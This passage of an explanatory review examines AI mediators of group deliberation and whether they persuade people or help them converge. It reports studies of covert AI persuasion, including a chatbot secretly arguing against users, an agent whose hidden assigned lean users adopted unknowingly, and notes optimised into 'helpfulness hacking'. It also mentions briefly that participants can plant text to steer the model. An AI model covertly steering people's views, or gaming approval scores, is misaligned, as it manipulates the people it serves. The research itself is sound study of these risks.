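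People can be wrong about whether they are in a minority, so the researchers also used embeddings to identify opinions that were unusual for their side or theme. The summaries represented these less well too, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers picked opinions at random in the same proportions, the gap was only 0.001–0.002, so comparing a small set with a large one doesn't by itself explain the result.

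The two sets of minority opinions hardly overlapped. Many people who felt outnumbered had expressed fairly common views, often hesitantly. People with unusual arguments, such as one participant who thought tariffs would help restart conversations about race, often didn't know their arguments were unusual. The score gaps are modest, and the trained model that produced all the scores might have trouble detecting a hesitant or odd opinion even when the summary includes it.

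Even so, they suggest that a mediator for 1,000 people could increase the drift towards the majority just by leaving out rare arguments while presenting the common ones in full. The position axis might not show this, because a summary can give opponents of tariffs their due weight and still drop the reasons that only a few of them gave.

### How far a hidden lean could move people

We can know that a mediator has a lean without knowing how much it would change anyone's mind. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) provide the most reassuring evidence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to use a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert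 argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

Most people presumably don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so the covert version may have had few chances to argue. Velez and colleagues similarly note that chatbots can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation. A mediator's participants, however, have agreed to discuss a particular question, and they read several statements about it closely enough to rate and rank them. But a group statement is short and tries to accommodate both sides. A biased mediator would therefore probably move people more than the covert chatbot did and less than the open conversation. That wide range includes the 12- and 15-point shifts on asylum and prisons.

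People can also follow an AI's lean without noticing it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI agent and recommended whether to adopt a policy. At each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would lean towards. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the participants didn't know its lean had been assigned. They went along with it 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

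We can't infer much from the 86% about the size of the effect in a mediated group, because technical choices between two reasonable methods are much easier to influence than views on immigration, and these specialists worked with the agent interactively. But the trial does make it less reassuring that the Habermas Machine's users almost never reported unwanted pressure. Unlike the tests on the citizens' assembly, the trial used a coin flip to decide which way the agent leaned, so a difference between participants given opposite leans must come from the lean itself.

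### Participants who misstate their views

Group members can also try to set the group's direction by writing opinions they don't hold. Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that the system relies on people being sincere, and that some may learn to manipulate the result after using it repeatedly.

Exaggeration is the simplest method. Suppose five people's true opinions on a proposal score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on the position axis, averaging 0.48. If the most supportive person writes as though their score were 1.0, the average rises to 0.54. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) notes that averaging can reward people for misrepresenting their judgments. It also proves that, outside a class of simple problems, no rule that accepts every combination of judgments, treats everyone equally and meets two further conditions can be completely immune to manipulation. The theorem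 is about formal judgments, so it doesn't apply directly to paragraphs, but there is little reason to expect paragraphs to be harder to manipulate.

The machine's voting rule offers some protection against exaggeration. If people prefer statements close to their own position, a head-to-head vote tends to favour the draft nearest to the middle member, who is still at 0.5 after the exaggeration. The drafts are more vulnerable because the model reads everyone's opinions before writing them. The initial statements weighted minorities in proportion to their numbers, which suggests that the drafts behave somewhat like an average. If an exaggerated opinion pulls all 16 drafts upwards, people can only vote for drafts that have already moved.

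Participants could also exploit the critique round. The minority's weight rose from 0.29 to 0.36 after critiques, and if objections caused that increase, a member of the majority could gain by inventing objections. Participants can also plant text meant to steer the model itself. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) finds that off-the-shelf models are vulnerable to this and substantially reduces the vulnerability with a set of defences.

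People also exaggerate their views in ordinary meetings, and Tessler and colleagues mention strategic extremism as one of the faults of face-to-face deliberation. But in a meeting, someone can ask an exaggerator whether they mean it. Participants in the DeepMind experiments had little reason to exaggerate, since nothing depended on the outcome. If a council used a mediator's statement to decide on a parking scheme, residents would have a reason to exaggerate, and their neighbours couldn't challenge them because they would be writing in private.

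## How to tell persuasion from genuine convergence

The chance to challenge a speaker is central to the theory of Jürgen Habermas, after whom the Habermas Machine is named. His *Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) distinguishes two ways of using language with other people. In communicative action, speakers want to reach an understanding, with listeners agreeing only if the reasons convince them. In strategic action, a speaker wants a particular response and chooses whatever words will produce it. A system that selects statements for predicted approval looks strategic by this standard, but its readers may still be responding to each other's reasons. Researchers who study human deliberation have measures that could help determine whether they are, though no single measure is enough.

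### Which kind of action the machine performs

Speech can have a goal without being strategic. Someone who argues for lower speed limits to save lives is acting communicatively if they believe their reasons and are ready to defend them. As Baurmann explains in *Understanding as an Aim and Aims of Understanding*, a strategic speaker picks the means that seem to suit the situation and calculates which consequences might hinder success.

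Tessler and colleagues write that the theory of communicative action inspired the Habermas Machine and that the machine's goal was to maximize group approval ratings. That goal fits badly with the theory, because a draft with a weaker argument wins the simulated election if the group's members are likely to rank it higher.

The AI writing a consensus statement may not be an actor at all. According to *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots aren't proper communicative agents in Habermas's sense, because they adapt to what users write without reflecting on their own norms and revising them. The same argument seems to count against calling them strategic agents.

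It may be more useful to look at how the members influence each other. If one member's point about fuel and pollution convinces another, the machine has only passed on a reason. This is the strongest argument for seeing AI mediation as communicative. But the simulated election still determines which reasons are passed on, and the reader can't ask the writer what they meant.

Habermas's theory also suggests a practical test, which is to tell participants in a mediated session exactly how the system chose their statement. Any influence that depended on their not knowing should then weaken. Strategic speakers often have to hide what they are doing, whereas someone who relies on good reasons loses nothing by admitting that they hoped to convince. For example, an estate agent who mentions a rival buyer to hurry a customer can't reveal that purpose without ruining the trick.

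### The critics and DeepMind's replies

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, thinks the developers of the Habermas Machine misread the philosopher they named it after. In Habermas's account, people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement, since otherwise giving reasons would be pointless. They may still fail to agree, and Habermas called consensus "unattainable" in a 2022 article. The machine instead makes agreement the goal. Palomo Hernández adds that it takes people's preferences as given and tries to satisfy them, whereas deliberation is supposed to help people work out what they should prefer.

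His most relevant claim is that argument between peers can't explain why participants changed their positions, since they never argue with each other. He attributes the change to the machine, which imposes a potential agreement that it predicts they will find acceptable. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, repeat the point and call the procedure a sort of "deliberation without citizens".

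This claim goes further than the evidence. Participants write arguments, the statement passes some of them on, and the critiques change the next version. Palomo Hernández analysed DeepMind's published descriptions of the design, which can't show why any participant changed position. He also writes that the design excludes ending without an explicit agreement, but well over half the groups in the first main cohort were still not unanimous at the end. He is right in the narrower sense that the machine returns a group statement even to people who have very little in common.

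Oleart and Palomo Hernández would probably not change their minds if experiments showed that the machine does not persuade people. They object to small selected assemblies, with or without AI, and want deliberation to run through parties, trade unions and social movements. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, is more sympathetic. He accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but sees problems with a consensus generator, including the kind of agreement it produces and whether it is morally inclusive.

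The essay in Communications of the ACM raises testable objections. DeepMind's study didn't measure whether participants came to respect people they disagreed with, and it relied on participants' own reports of whether they understood opposing views better. The machine might therefore have found a compromise in wording without resolving the underlying tensions, which the essay calls an "illusion of consensus". The essay also warns that people who regard AI as neutral may read its statements less critically.

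DeepMind's researchers answer objections of this kind partly by arguing that people can accept something as common ground without believing it. This helps explain why a divided group might endorse one text, but not why people's positions changed.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues also point out that a statement can record disagreement. A group that agrees on exactly where it disagrees has an agenda for its next discussion or a well-defined question to vote on. Much of Palomo Hernández's criticism would not apply to a machine that produced such statements. The present machine may not select them, though, because it was trained on people's rankings, and people may well prefer a text that takes their side to one that lists their differences.

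Their third answer is that the machine's outputs are only proposals, which the members can criticize, revise or reject. This is a good reply to the charge that the machine imposes agreement, and the experiments support it, since groups preferred revisions that took account of their critiques. But it does little to answer the charge of persuasion, because advertisements also persuade people who are free to reject them.

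*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) distinguishes two criteria. Under the "mirror" criterion, people should be able to recognize themselves in a description of what the public wants, and under the "reflective" criterion, they should have considered their aims alongside conflicting values. Endorsement is a decent measure of the first, but to assess the second, researchers need to know how people's views changed.

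### Deliberative polls as a yardstick

A deliberative poll tries to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it properly. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the method in 1988. Organizers poll a random, representative sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together in small groups. The participants also question experts who disagree with one another. Then they retake the poll.

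*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes using deliberative polls to judge the influence of AI. People rarely agree on which way an AI system should move opinion on taxes, but they might agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to change opinion. If conversations with AI change people's views in the same way as the polls did, that is some reason to think the AI's influence is benign.

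The study used 65 proposals from four American polls conducted between 2019 and 2023. The first three polls covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, and voting. The fourth, which Stanford ran with Meta, covered how chatbots should behave. The study randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, while the rest chatted to it about travel. The discussions lasted about ten minutes on average.

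On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers changed by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot ones. Hewitt and colleagues compared the average shift on each proposal with the one in the original poll. The two were positively related for the political proposals (*p* = 0.02) and the chatbot ones (*p* = 0.01). The relationship was not significant among people who had talked about travel (*p* = 0.46 and 0.26), so the discussion itself seems to have mattered. These *p*-values are evidence that a relationship exists, but they don't measure its strength. Noise in both sets of results would also make the relationship look weaker than it is.

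People's answers became more spread out after the conversations, with the standard deviation rising by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot ones, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The rise was statistically significant, but the difference from the travel group fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07). The average gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the conversations (+0.03, *p* = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more than people with opposing views do, but didn't test this.

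They also caution that a match in direction doesn't show that the same mechanism is at work. A poll might increase support for wind power because people learned what it costs, while a chatbot biased toward green policies could increase support by a similar amount just by sounding enthusiastic. Partly for this reason, they don't recommend training models to match the polls. A model trained that way would be rewarded for producing the right shifts by any means, which is much the same problem as training for endorsement.

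DeliberationBench tested one-to-one conversations, but researchers could put the same proposals to groups using the Habermas Machine. Average shifts similar to those in the polls would be reassuring. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because the polls gave people briefing materials and access to experts, and the machine offers neither. The spread of opinion would be almost useless as a test, because a mediator that persuaded everyone to adopt one view would reduce it just as much as one that helped them understand each other.

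### Opinion mixing

Two groups can end up with exactly the same set of opinions by different routes. Suppose five people rate a proposal from 0 to 10, and their ratings change in one of these ways:

| Person | Before | After, in the same order | After, in a new order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Cat | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Dev | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Eve | 9 | 7 | 6 |

The final ratings are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 either way, so the average and the spread are identical. In the first case, everyone has moved halfway towards the middle. In the second, Dev has gone from supporting the proposal to slightly opposing it, and Cat has become its strongest supporter. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) argues that the first pattern is consistent with conformity, while the second suggests that people have reconsidered the issue.

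They call this reshuffling "opinion mixing" and measure it with Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of people and checks whether the one who was more favourable before is still more favourable afterwards:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Five people make ten pairs. In the first case all ten keep their order, so τ = 1. In the second, six keep it and four reverse it, so τ = 0.2. Lower values mean more mixing.

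Goyal and colleagues applied the measure to two large online deliberative polls that Stanford ran with Meta. In the 2022 poll, 6,342 people from 32 countries discussed rules for virtual worlds, and a control group of 6,101 only answered the two surveys. The median τ was 0.248 for the deliberators and 0.296 for the controls, and the deliberators' opinions mixed more on 69 of the 71 questions. In the 2023 poll, on generative AI, the medians were 0.327 and 0.385, and the deliberators' opinions mixed more on 41 of 44 questions.

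The difference is very consistent but not large. In 2022, the share of pairs that kept their order, (1 + τ)/2, was about 62% for the deliberators and 65% for people who had done nothing between the surveys. Most of the reordering therefore comes from people giving somewhat different answers when asked twice, so the measure means little without a control group.

The controls' answers also became less spread out on about 97% of questions in both polls, although they hadn't discussed anything. So asking people again can be enough to make them look less divided. Discussion can leave people more divided, as it did the deliberators on 39% of questions in 2022 and 9% in 2023.

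This affects how we should read DeliberationBench, which used the American participants in the 2023 poll as part of its yardstick. In that poll, variance fell by a median of 9.3% among the deliberators and 5.8% among the controls. If the standard deviation began at about 3 points, which is plausible on this scale, it would have fallen by about 0.14 points for the deliberators and 0.09 for the controls. Perhaps more than half of the narrowing among the deliberators was not caused by deliberation.

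If a statement at position *s* moves everyone in a mediated group the same fraction *k* of the way towards it, a person at *x* moves to *x* + *k*(*s* − *x*). The gap between any two people shrinks to 1 − *k* of its former size, but their order stays the same, so there is no mixing. Strong convergence with no more mixing than in a control group would therefore be a warning sign of persuasion.

More mixing would be weaker evidence of genuine convergence, because a statement that persuaded Dev but had no effect on Cat would change their order through persuasion alone. Genuine convergence can also leave the order unchanged if everyone hears the same good argument and moves by the same amount. DeepMind has published the data from its experiments, so researchers could calculate the mixing and compare it with the mixing among people who only read each other's opinions.

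Goyal and colleagues also studied why people changed their opinions, using transcripts from a third event in which 617 participants from American colleges and universities discussed political, climate and economic reforms in 116 groups. They had language models rate 6,232 statements for whether they supported the proposal, how well they justified their point and how new it was. In groups where the discussion was one point more supportive on a scale from 0 to 2, opinion moved 1.60 points further towards the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10. Even among people who had said nothing on that topic, opinion moved 1.19 points further.

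The relationship was stronger where speakers justified their points better, and novelty made no detectable difference. This fits the idea that people respond to reasons. But the third event had no control group, and some people may have spoken more supportively because they had already changed their minds. The models also scored justification by whether a statement included examples or anecdotes. Although a good anecdote can be a reason, it can also be one of the most effective ways to sway people without giving them a reason.

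### Consistency between reasons and preferences

The Deliberative Reason Index, which Simon Niemeyer and colleagues developed, tests whether people who agree about the reasons also agree about what to do. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as "Most drivers can judge a safe speed for themselves", and rank the policy options. For every pair of people, the researchers then calculate one correlation between their ratings of the considerations and another between their rankings of the policies. If the two correlations are equal, the pair is perfectly consistent. The inconsistency is the distance from that ideal on a graph of one correlation against the other:

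$$d = \frac{|r_{\text{considerations}} - r_{\text{preferences}}|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A smaller average distance gives the group a higher index. Agreement alone doesn't raise the index, because two people who disagree about both the reasons and the policy can be perfectly consistent. This should appeal to critics who object to treating consensus as the goal.

Suppose two people disagree about speed limits, and their policy rankings and their views on the considerations both correlate at −0.3, so the distance used in the index is 0. They then read a confident group statement in favour of better enforcement. Afterwards their policy rankings correlate at 0.6, but their views on the considerations haven't changed, so the distance rises to 0.64. The pair may well be less divided by DeepMind's measure, but the index would fall because they have moved closer on policy without moving closer on the reasons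 for it.

The index would miss persuasion by a slanted text that gave reasons for its conclusion, since readers could come to agree on both. It can also penalize a sensible compromise. One person may want fewer prisoners in order to save money and another because most offenders can be rehabilitated. Both have good reasons to support the same policy, but the index would count them as inconsistent.

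Tessler, Evans and colleagues mention this kind of consistency as one aspect of good deliberation, but they don't report measuring it for the Habermas Machine. Participants in the 2024 study gave their position on each question but didn't rate a list of considerations, so researchers would need to collect new data. The data would be worth collecting because the index can distinguish people who share only a conclusion from people who also share an understanding of the issue.

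### Predictions that researchers could test

If persuasion by the text caused nearly all the movement in members' views, we would expect different evidence than if genuine convergence did. The table compares the two cases. Genuine convergence here includes cases where one member's reason convinces another after the machine passes it on.

| Test | Persuasion by the text | Genuine convergence |
|---|---|---|
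| Ask for positions again after several weeks | Most of the shift has gone | More of it remains |
| Ask people for the other members' reasons | They remember the conclusion better than the reasons | They can give reasons that other members wrote |
| Reword the statement but keep its reasons | The size of the shift changes | The shift stays about the same |
| Use a statement based on another group's opinions | Positions move about as far | Positions move less |
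| Explain how the system chose the statement | Much of the shift disappears | Most of it survives |

Checking whether people keep their new views is probably the easiest test to run and the least informative. The effect of the AI systems that out-persuaded elite debaters mostly faded within months, but people who change their minds for good reasons can also return to their old views once they forget those reasons.

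To test recall, researchers could ask participants for the best argument against their own view and compare their answers with the paragraphs the group wrote. It would be especially revealing if people credited the group with an idea that only the machine had proposed. Good recall alone wouldn't show genuine convergence, because the people who read each other's raw opinions had the chance to learn the others' reasons and still didn't converge.

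A rewording test could replace "We believe" with "Most members think", or present the same reasons as a plain list, but it would need a large sample. In the three main cohorts, of about 560 people each, the change in group agreement had a standard error of about 1.8 points. With that many people per wording, an experiment comparing two wordings could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, which is nearly the whole effect. Detecting a 4-point difference would take about 1,800 people per wording.

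Showing people a statement written for another group would test whether their own opinions matter, and it is one of the comparisons the 2024 study lacks. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes a related check on the text, in which the system removes one person's contribution and rewrites the passage to see what changes. That would show whose opinions shaped the statement but, like DeepMind's earlier test of leaving people's opinions out, it wouldn't show whether those opinions moved the readers.

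The closest test of Habermas's own distinction is to tell participants that the system chose the text because it predicted people would approve of it, then see whether they return to their earlier positions. Some people distrust algorithms whatever their merits, however, and might abandon even a well-founded change of mind. To account for this, researchers could give other groups the same text and tell them that a human mediator chose it in the same way. If participants returned to their earlier positions to the same extent under both descriptions, the cause would more likely be the selection for approval than a dislike of AI. The Communications of the ACM essay similarly recommends testing whether people judge identical statements differently when they think a machine wrote them.

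## How other mediator designs affect group opinion

Some newer designs reward a mediator much less for changing people's minds. They score a text against what people wrote before reading it, or they don't select texts for approval at all. But an AI can influence a group even without being rewarded for it. In one pair of experiments, AI facilitators given simple instructions to help the group seem to have shifted real money between charities. For most of these designs, researchers measured whether people liked the result but not whether it changed their positions.

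### Several statements instead of one

A mediator that has to please a whole divided group with one statement can find a compromise, be vague or change minds. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that produces a slate of statements, each representing an equal share of the participants. This reduces the pressure to please everyone with one statement, because people on opposite sides can each have a statement that fits them.

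To summarize the views of 100 people in five statements, a language model writes candidate statements and predicts how each person would rate each one. A candidate's score is its 20th-highest predicted rating, so it scores well only if at least 20 people are predicted to like it. The candidate with the highest score becomes the first statement, the 20 people predicted to like it most leave the pool, and the process repeats with the other 80.

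If the predictions are perfect and the model always finds the best statement, the slate provably has a property called balanced justified representation. Write *n* for the number of people, *k* for the number of statements, *u*ᵢ(α) for person *i*'s rating of statement α, and ω(*i*) for the statement that represents person *i*. The property says that there is no group *S*, statement α and rating level θ for which

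$$|S| \ge \frac{n}{k}, \quad u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta \ \text{ and } \ u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta \ \text{ for every } i \in S$$

If a group is large enough to deserve a statement, and some possible statement would satisfy all its members to a certain level, then the slate must satisfy at least one of them to that level.

For example, suppose ten people want a slate of two statements about speed limits, so that each statement represents five people. They would rate three candidates like this, on a scale from 0 to 6:

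| Statement | Five people who want lower limits | Five people who want no change |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the limits | 6 | 0 |
| Keep the limits | 0 | 6 |
| Enforce the limits better | 3 | 3 |

A mediator that returned one statement and tried to maximize the lowest rating in the group would choose better enforcement. It could then raise that rating further by persuading both sides that enforcement was what they wanted. A slate of two enforcement statements would break the guarantee, because the five people who want lower limits are enough to claim a statement and would all prefer "lower the limits". The procedure instead picks "lower the limits" and "keep the limits". The people these statements represent already give them top ratings, so persuasion could not raise those ratings.

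The guarantee covers a view only if enough people share it. If eight people wanted lower limits and two wanted no change, the two would be too few to be guaranteed a statement. In a group of five, a lone dissenter is guaranteed one only if the slate has five statements, which would be little more than polished versions of the original opinions. In the 2024 study, groups whose members read each other's raw opinions didn't converge, so a slate might not bring people closer together, which is acceptable if the purpose is to show what people think.

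Fish and colleagues tried the method in August 2024. They collected the views of 100 US residents on abortion, and OpenAI's GPT-4o turned these into a slate of five statements. Another 100 people rated how well each statement captured their viewpoint. For the statement assigned to represent them, 84 people chose one of the top two ratings, "excellently" or "exceptionally". The figure for a slate that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt was 78, so the improvement was fairly small. The researchers matched people to statements after seeing the ratings, to maximize the average rating, which inflates both figures.

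Asking people how well a text captures their viewpoint tests fit better than asking whether they agree with it, although a persuasive text could still raise their ratings. The model that predicted the ratings also had less chance to learn what persuades people, because it received each person's written answers and their ratings of a few example statements but wasn't trained on how earlier readers had reacted. However, the pilot didn't measure opinion shift, and the people whose views went into the slate never saw it.

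A slate can also mislead readers about how many people hold each view. Suppose nine people share an opinion and one holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would represent everyone, but a reader might conclude that the group was evenly split. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) therefore give the whole slate a word budget and require the nine people's view to fill nine tenths of it.

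Boehmer and colleagues also work out how far the guarantee weakens when the language model makes mistakes. If its predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β points and its statements can fall short of their target rating by up to δ points, a group may be worse off than it should be by up to 2β + δ points, and no procedure can guarantee a smaller loss. In the abortion pilot, GPT-4o's predictions were wrong by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Since β has to cover the largest error, the formal guarantee is probably weak in practice. Boehmer and colleagues' system did better than four simpler ones at summarizing drug reviews and suggestions for improving an American city, but a language model supplied the ratings.

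### Building fairness into each word

Blair and Larson apply the fairness rule while the text is being written, so there are no finished drafts to vote on. They represent each member by a language model prompted with that member's opinion. At every step, each model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word).

Suppose the statement so far is "Speed limits should be". One member's model gives "lower" a probability of 0.50, "unchanged" 0.05 and "enforced" 0.20. The other member's model gives them 0.04, 0.40 and 0.15. The lowest probabilities are 0.04 for "lower", 0.05 for "unchanged" and 0.15 for "enforced", so "enforced" is the fairest next word. A word that suits everyone can still lead into a sentence that doesn't, so the system searches ahead for the statement *X* with the highest value of

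$$\min_i \sum_{t} \log \pi_i(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

where π*ᵢ* is the probability that member *i*'s model gives to word *a*ₜ after the words before it. The sum measures how likely that member's model would be to write the whole statement, and the minimum picks out the member it suits least.

This score depends only on what members wrote beforehand, so a statement gets no credit for persuading its readers. Of the designs discussed, this one most clearly removes the reward for changing minds. The drawback, as with any rule based on initial preferences, is that a good new argument gets no credit either.

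A high score may just mean that the wording is bland, because stock phrases are fairly probable whatever someone's opinion. The score also favours short statements unless the designer corrects for length, because each extra word can only lower the sum. Blair and Larson report that their search serves the least satisfied member better than the Habermas Machine does, but they tested it with models in place of the members. Only an experiment with people could show whether they find the statements acceptable, let alone whether the statements leave their opinions unchanged.

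They also propose choosing a statement by lottery, with probabilities that maximize the product of everyone's expected satisfaction. If seven people accept only statement X, three accept only statement Y, and the lottery picks X with probability *p*, that product is *p*⁷(1 − *p*)³, which is largest at *p* = 0.7. The three people, who make up 30% of the group, therefore get their statement 30% of the time. The resulting lottery is in what economists call the core, meaning that no subgroup could use its own share of the probability to do better for its members.

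A proportional compromise almost always falls on the majority's side of the midpoint, whereas this lottery would sometimes give a group the minority's statement. If people's opinions move towards whatever statement they read, they would no longer shift towards the majority in every session. However, the lottery is fair only before the draw, because a group that meets once gets a single statement. In a group split seven to three, either three or seven members would reject it.

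### Fact-checking notes that both sides find helpful

The generate-and-select procedure is also used in fact-checking. On the social network X, volunteers write short "Community Notes" that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) combines several notes on the same post into one. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes 100 candidates. A neural network trained on 2.1 million ratings predicts how a jury of randomly chosen raters would judge each candidate, and the system selects the one with the highest predicted score. It also rejects candidates that contain opinions, biased language or links that weren't in the original notes.

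X doesn't simply average the ratings, and neither does the simulated jury. As Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, explain, the algorithm models rater *u*'s rating of note *n* as

$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the general level of ratings, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ is how well the note's slant matches the rater's viewpoint. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's score. If left-leaning raters like a note and right-leaning raters dislike it, the viewpoint term accounts for most of the difference and the score stays low. A note gets a high score only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

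This filters out partisan appeal well, but not persuasion. A note that wins over both sides by sounding authoritative still scores highly. Li, De and colleagues warn about this and call it "helpfulness hacking". They also expect that a model trained to maximize the score would settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, and suggest also rewarding it for trying new approaches.

Participants in De and colleagues' main experiment preferred the Supernote to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. The researchers included only posts where their scoring model predicted that the Supernote would win, so this result applies only to notes the system would publish. In a follow-up with 20 participants, the Supernote beat a randomly chosen candidate 61.5% of the time. That comparison isolates the selection step and confirms that it matters, as it seems to in the Habermas Machine. Neither experiment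 measured whether the notes changed people's beliefs about the posts.

AI-written notes are now common on X. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, used their own AI writer to publish 1,614 notes over three months and compared them with human notes on the same posts. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. So notes can be more popular overall without being much more popular with every political group, even on a platform designed to reward agreement across political lines.

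Their writer was a prompted system. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes a later writer at X that the community guides partly through model training. The paper credits AI writers with supporting 86% growth in the number of notes shown widely on X. Human raters still decide which notes appear, and people can check whether a popular note is true, which they can't do with most group statements.

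### Adding missing views

An AI can also try to bring more views into a discussion instead of seeking common ground. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches in live text chats about Dutch climate policy. They grouped more than 12,000 people's answers to a national survey into typical personas. Every few minutes, one AI picked a persona whose view was missing from the chat and argued for that view with evidence from a library of documents. The other AI summarized what people had said, pointed out common ground and suggested a compromise.

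With the common-ground AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. One of them started with three opponents of the policy and one supporter. With the missing-views AI, most groups became more moderate. Participants also rated the missing-views AI higher for balancing the arguments (an average of 5.17, against 3.98) and for reducing the pressure to conform (4.50 against 3.86).

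This is limited evidence against seeking common ground. Only 16 master's students took part, all of them in both conditions. If groups moved at random, the most likely result would be for two of the four to move towards their initial lean. Xia and colleagues call the findings descriptive.

The study still illustrates how a group can reach agreement by becoming more extreme. If the lone supporter gives in to three opponents, group agreement rises from 50 points to 100, which would be a success by DeepMind's measure.

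The missing-views AI openly tries to make people reconsider by giving them arguments. This is much closer to rational persuasion than selecting a text for approval, because participants can see which view the AI is defending and argue back. The AI's hidden influence is in the choice of persona. If the model repeatedly chose a homeowner worried about costs as the missing voice, it would push every group the same way, however fair each message was.

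### Reflection before the discussion

In the American trial by Li and colleagues, the chatbot asked people before the discussion what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. It wrote nothing for the group. The researchers didn't select its questions for their effect on opinions or for how much people liked them, so there was no direct reward for changing minds.

Of the 391 groups, those that reflected with the chatbot then had better discussions than those that watched an unrelated video (*d* = 0.31, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations) or reflected alone (*d* = 0.27). About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed. A language model scored the discussions on criteria such as how well people justified their views and whether they respected counterarguments. The same model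 ran the chatbot, which could have biased the scores, but checks against another model and human judgments supported them.

Although the chatbot groups converged most, the average person's total change, from the first rating to the last, was about the same in all three conditions: 0.73 of a point on a seven-point scale with the chatbot, 0.76 after reflecting alone and 0.79 after the video. The timing differed, with 30.1% of people changing their rating while reflecting with the chatbot, compared with 23.0% of those who reflected alone and 17.4% of those who watched the video. The video group then caught up by changing more during the discussion.

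Li and colleagues take the equal totals as a sign that the chatbot didn't steer people. The totals alone are weak evidence, since two groups can move equally far in opposite directions, but they also found that the direction didn't differ. In every condition, people on average turned somewhat against police use of live facial recognition and against work requirements for Medicaid, the health programme for poorer Americans. The chatbot seems to have brought forward changes that the discussion would have caused anyway.

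This is the most encouraging result for any of these designs because people had better discussions and closer opinions, with no sign of extra influence. The trial doesn't show whether reading a group statement after reflecting with the chatbot would undo the benefit.

*How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes an experiment in Finland that should help to separate the effects of AI at different stages of deliberation. In spring 2026, about 400 university students deliberated on the use of AI in higher education. The four conditions differ in whether AI helps people learn about the topic and whether it helps integrate their viewpoints. The students answered surveys before and after, so the researchers can compare changes in attitude as well as satisfaction. The published abstract gives no results.

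### Facilitators in a live discussion

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed for five minutes how to divide a budget between three charities, and each person then proposed a division. The researchers gave $7,200 to charity based on these proposals, giving more weight to groups whose members agreed.

The first study (204 people) compared facilitators based on three commercial models. The second (675 people) compared two facilitators with no facilitator. One facilitator mainly summarized, while the other followed a set of principles and stepped in when, for example, a group agreed without giving reasons.

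Neither facilitator made groups agree significantly more. There was little room for improvement, since the median score after the first discussion was already about 91 out of 100. But the facilitators seem to have changed where the money went. People gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the principles-based facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarizing one, than people in groups with no facilitator.

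Parisi and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, and with nine charities and two facilitators there were 18 chances to find a difference. Both results (*p* < 0.001) would survive a correction for 18 comparisons. However, the comparison uses people's final choices, so part of the gap could come from what they happened to favour before talking.

In the transcripts, the facilitators often repeated and formalized unusual proposals. If someone suggests giving a charity only 10% and the facilitator includes that figure in a neat summary, it becomes a starting point for everyone else. This can happen without anyone intending it or any reward for persuasion. A group statement could have the same effect by presenting one member's odd idea as confidently as a view four people share.

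Participants clearly preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But they didn't share turns any more evenly than without one, and they took slightly fewer turns (14 per discussion instead of 15). In the first study, the facilitator based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 540 words per discussion, while the three participants together wrote about 116.

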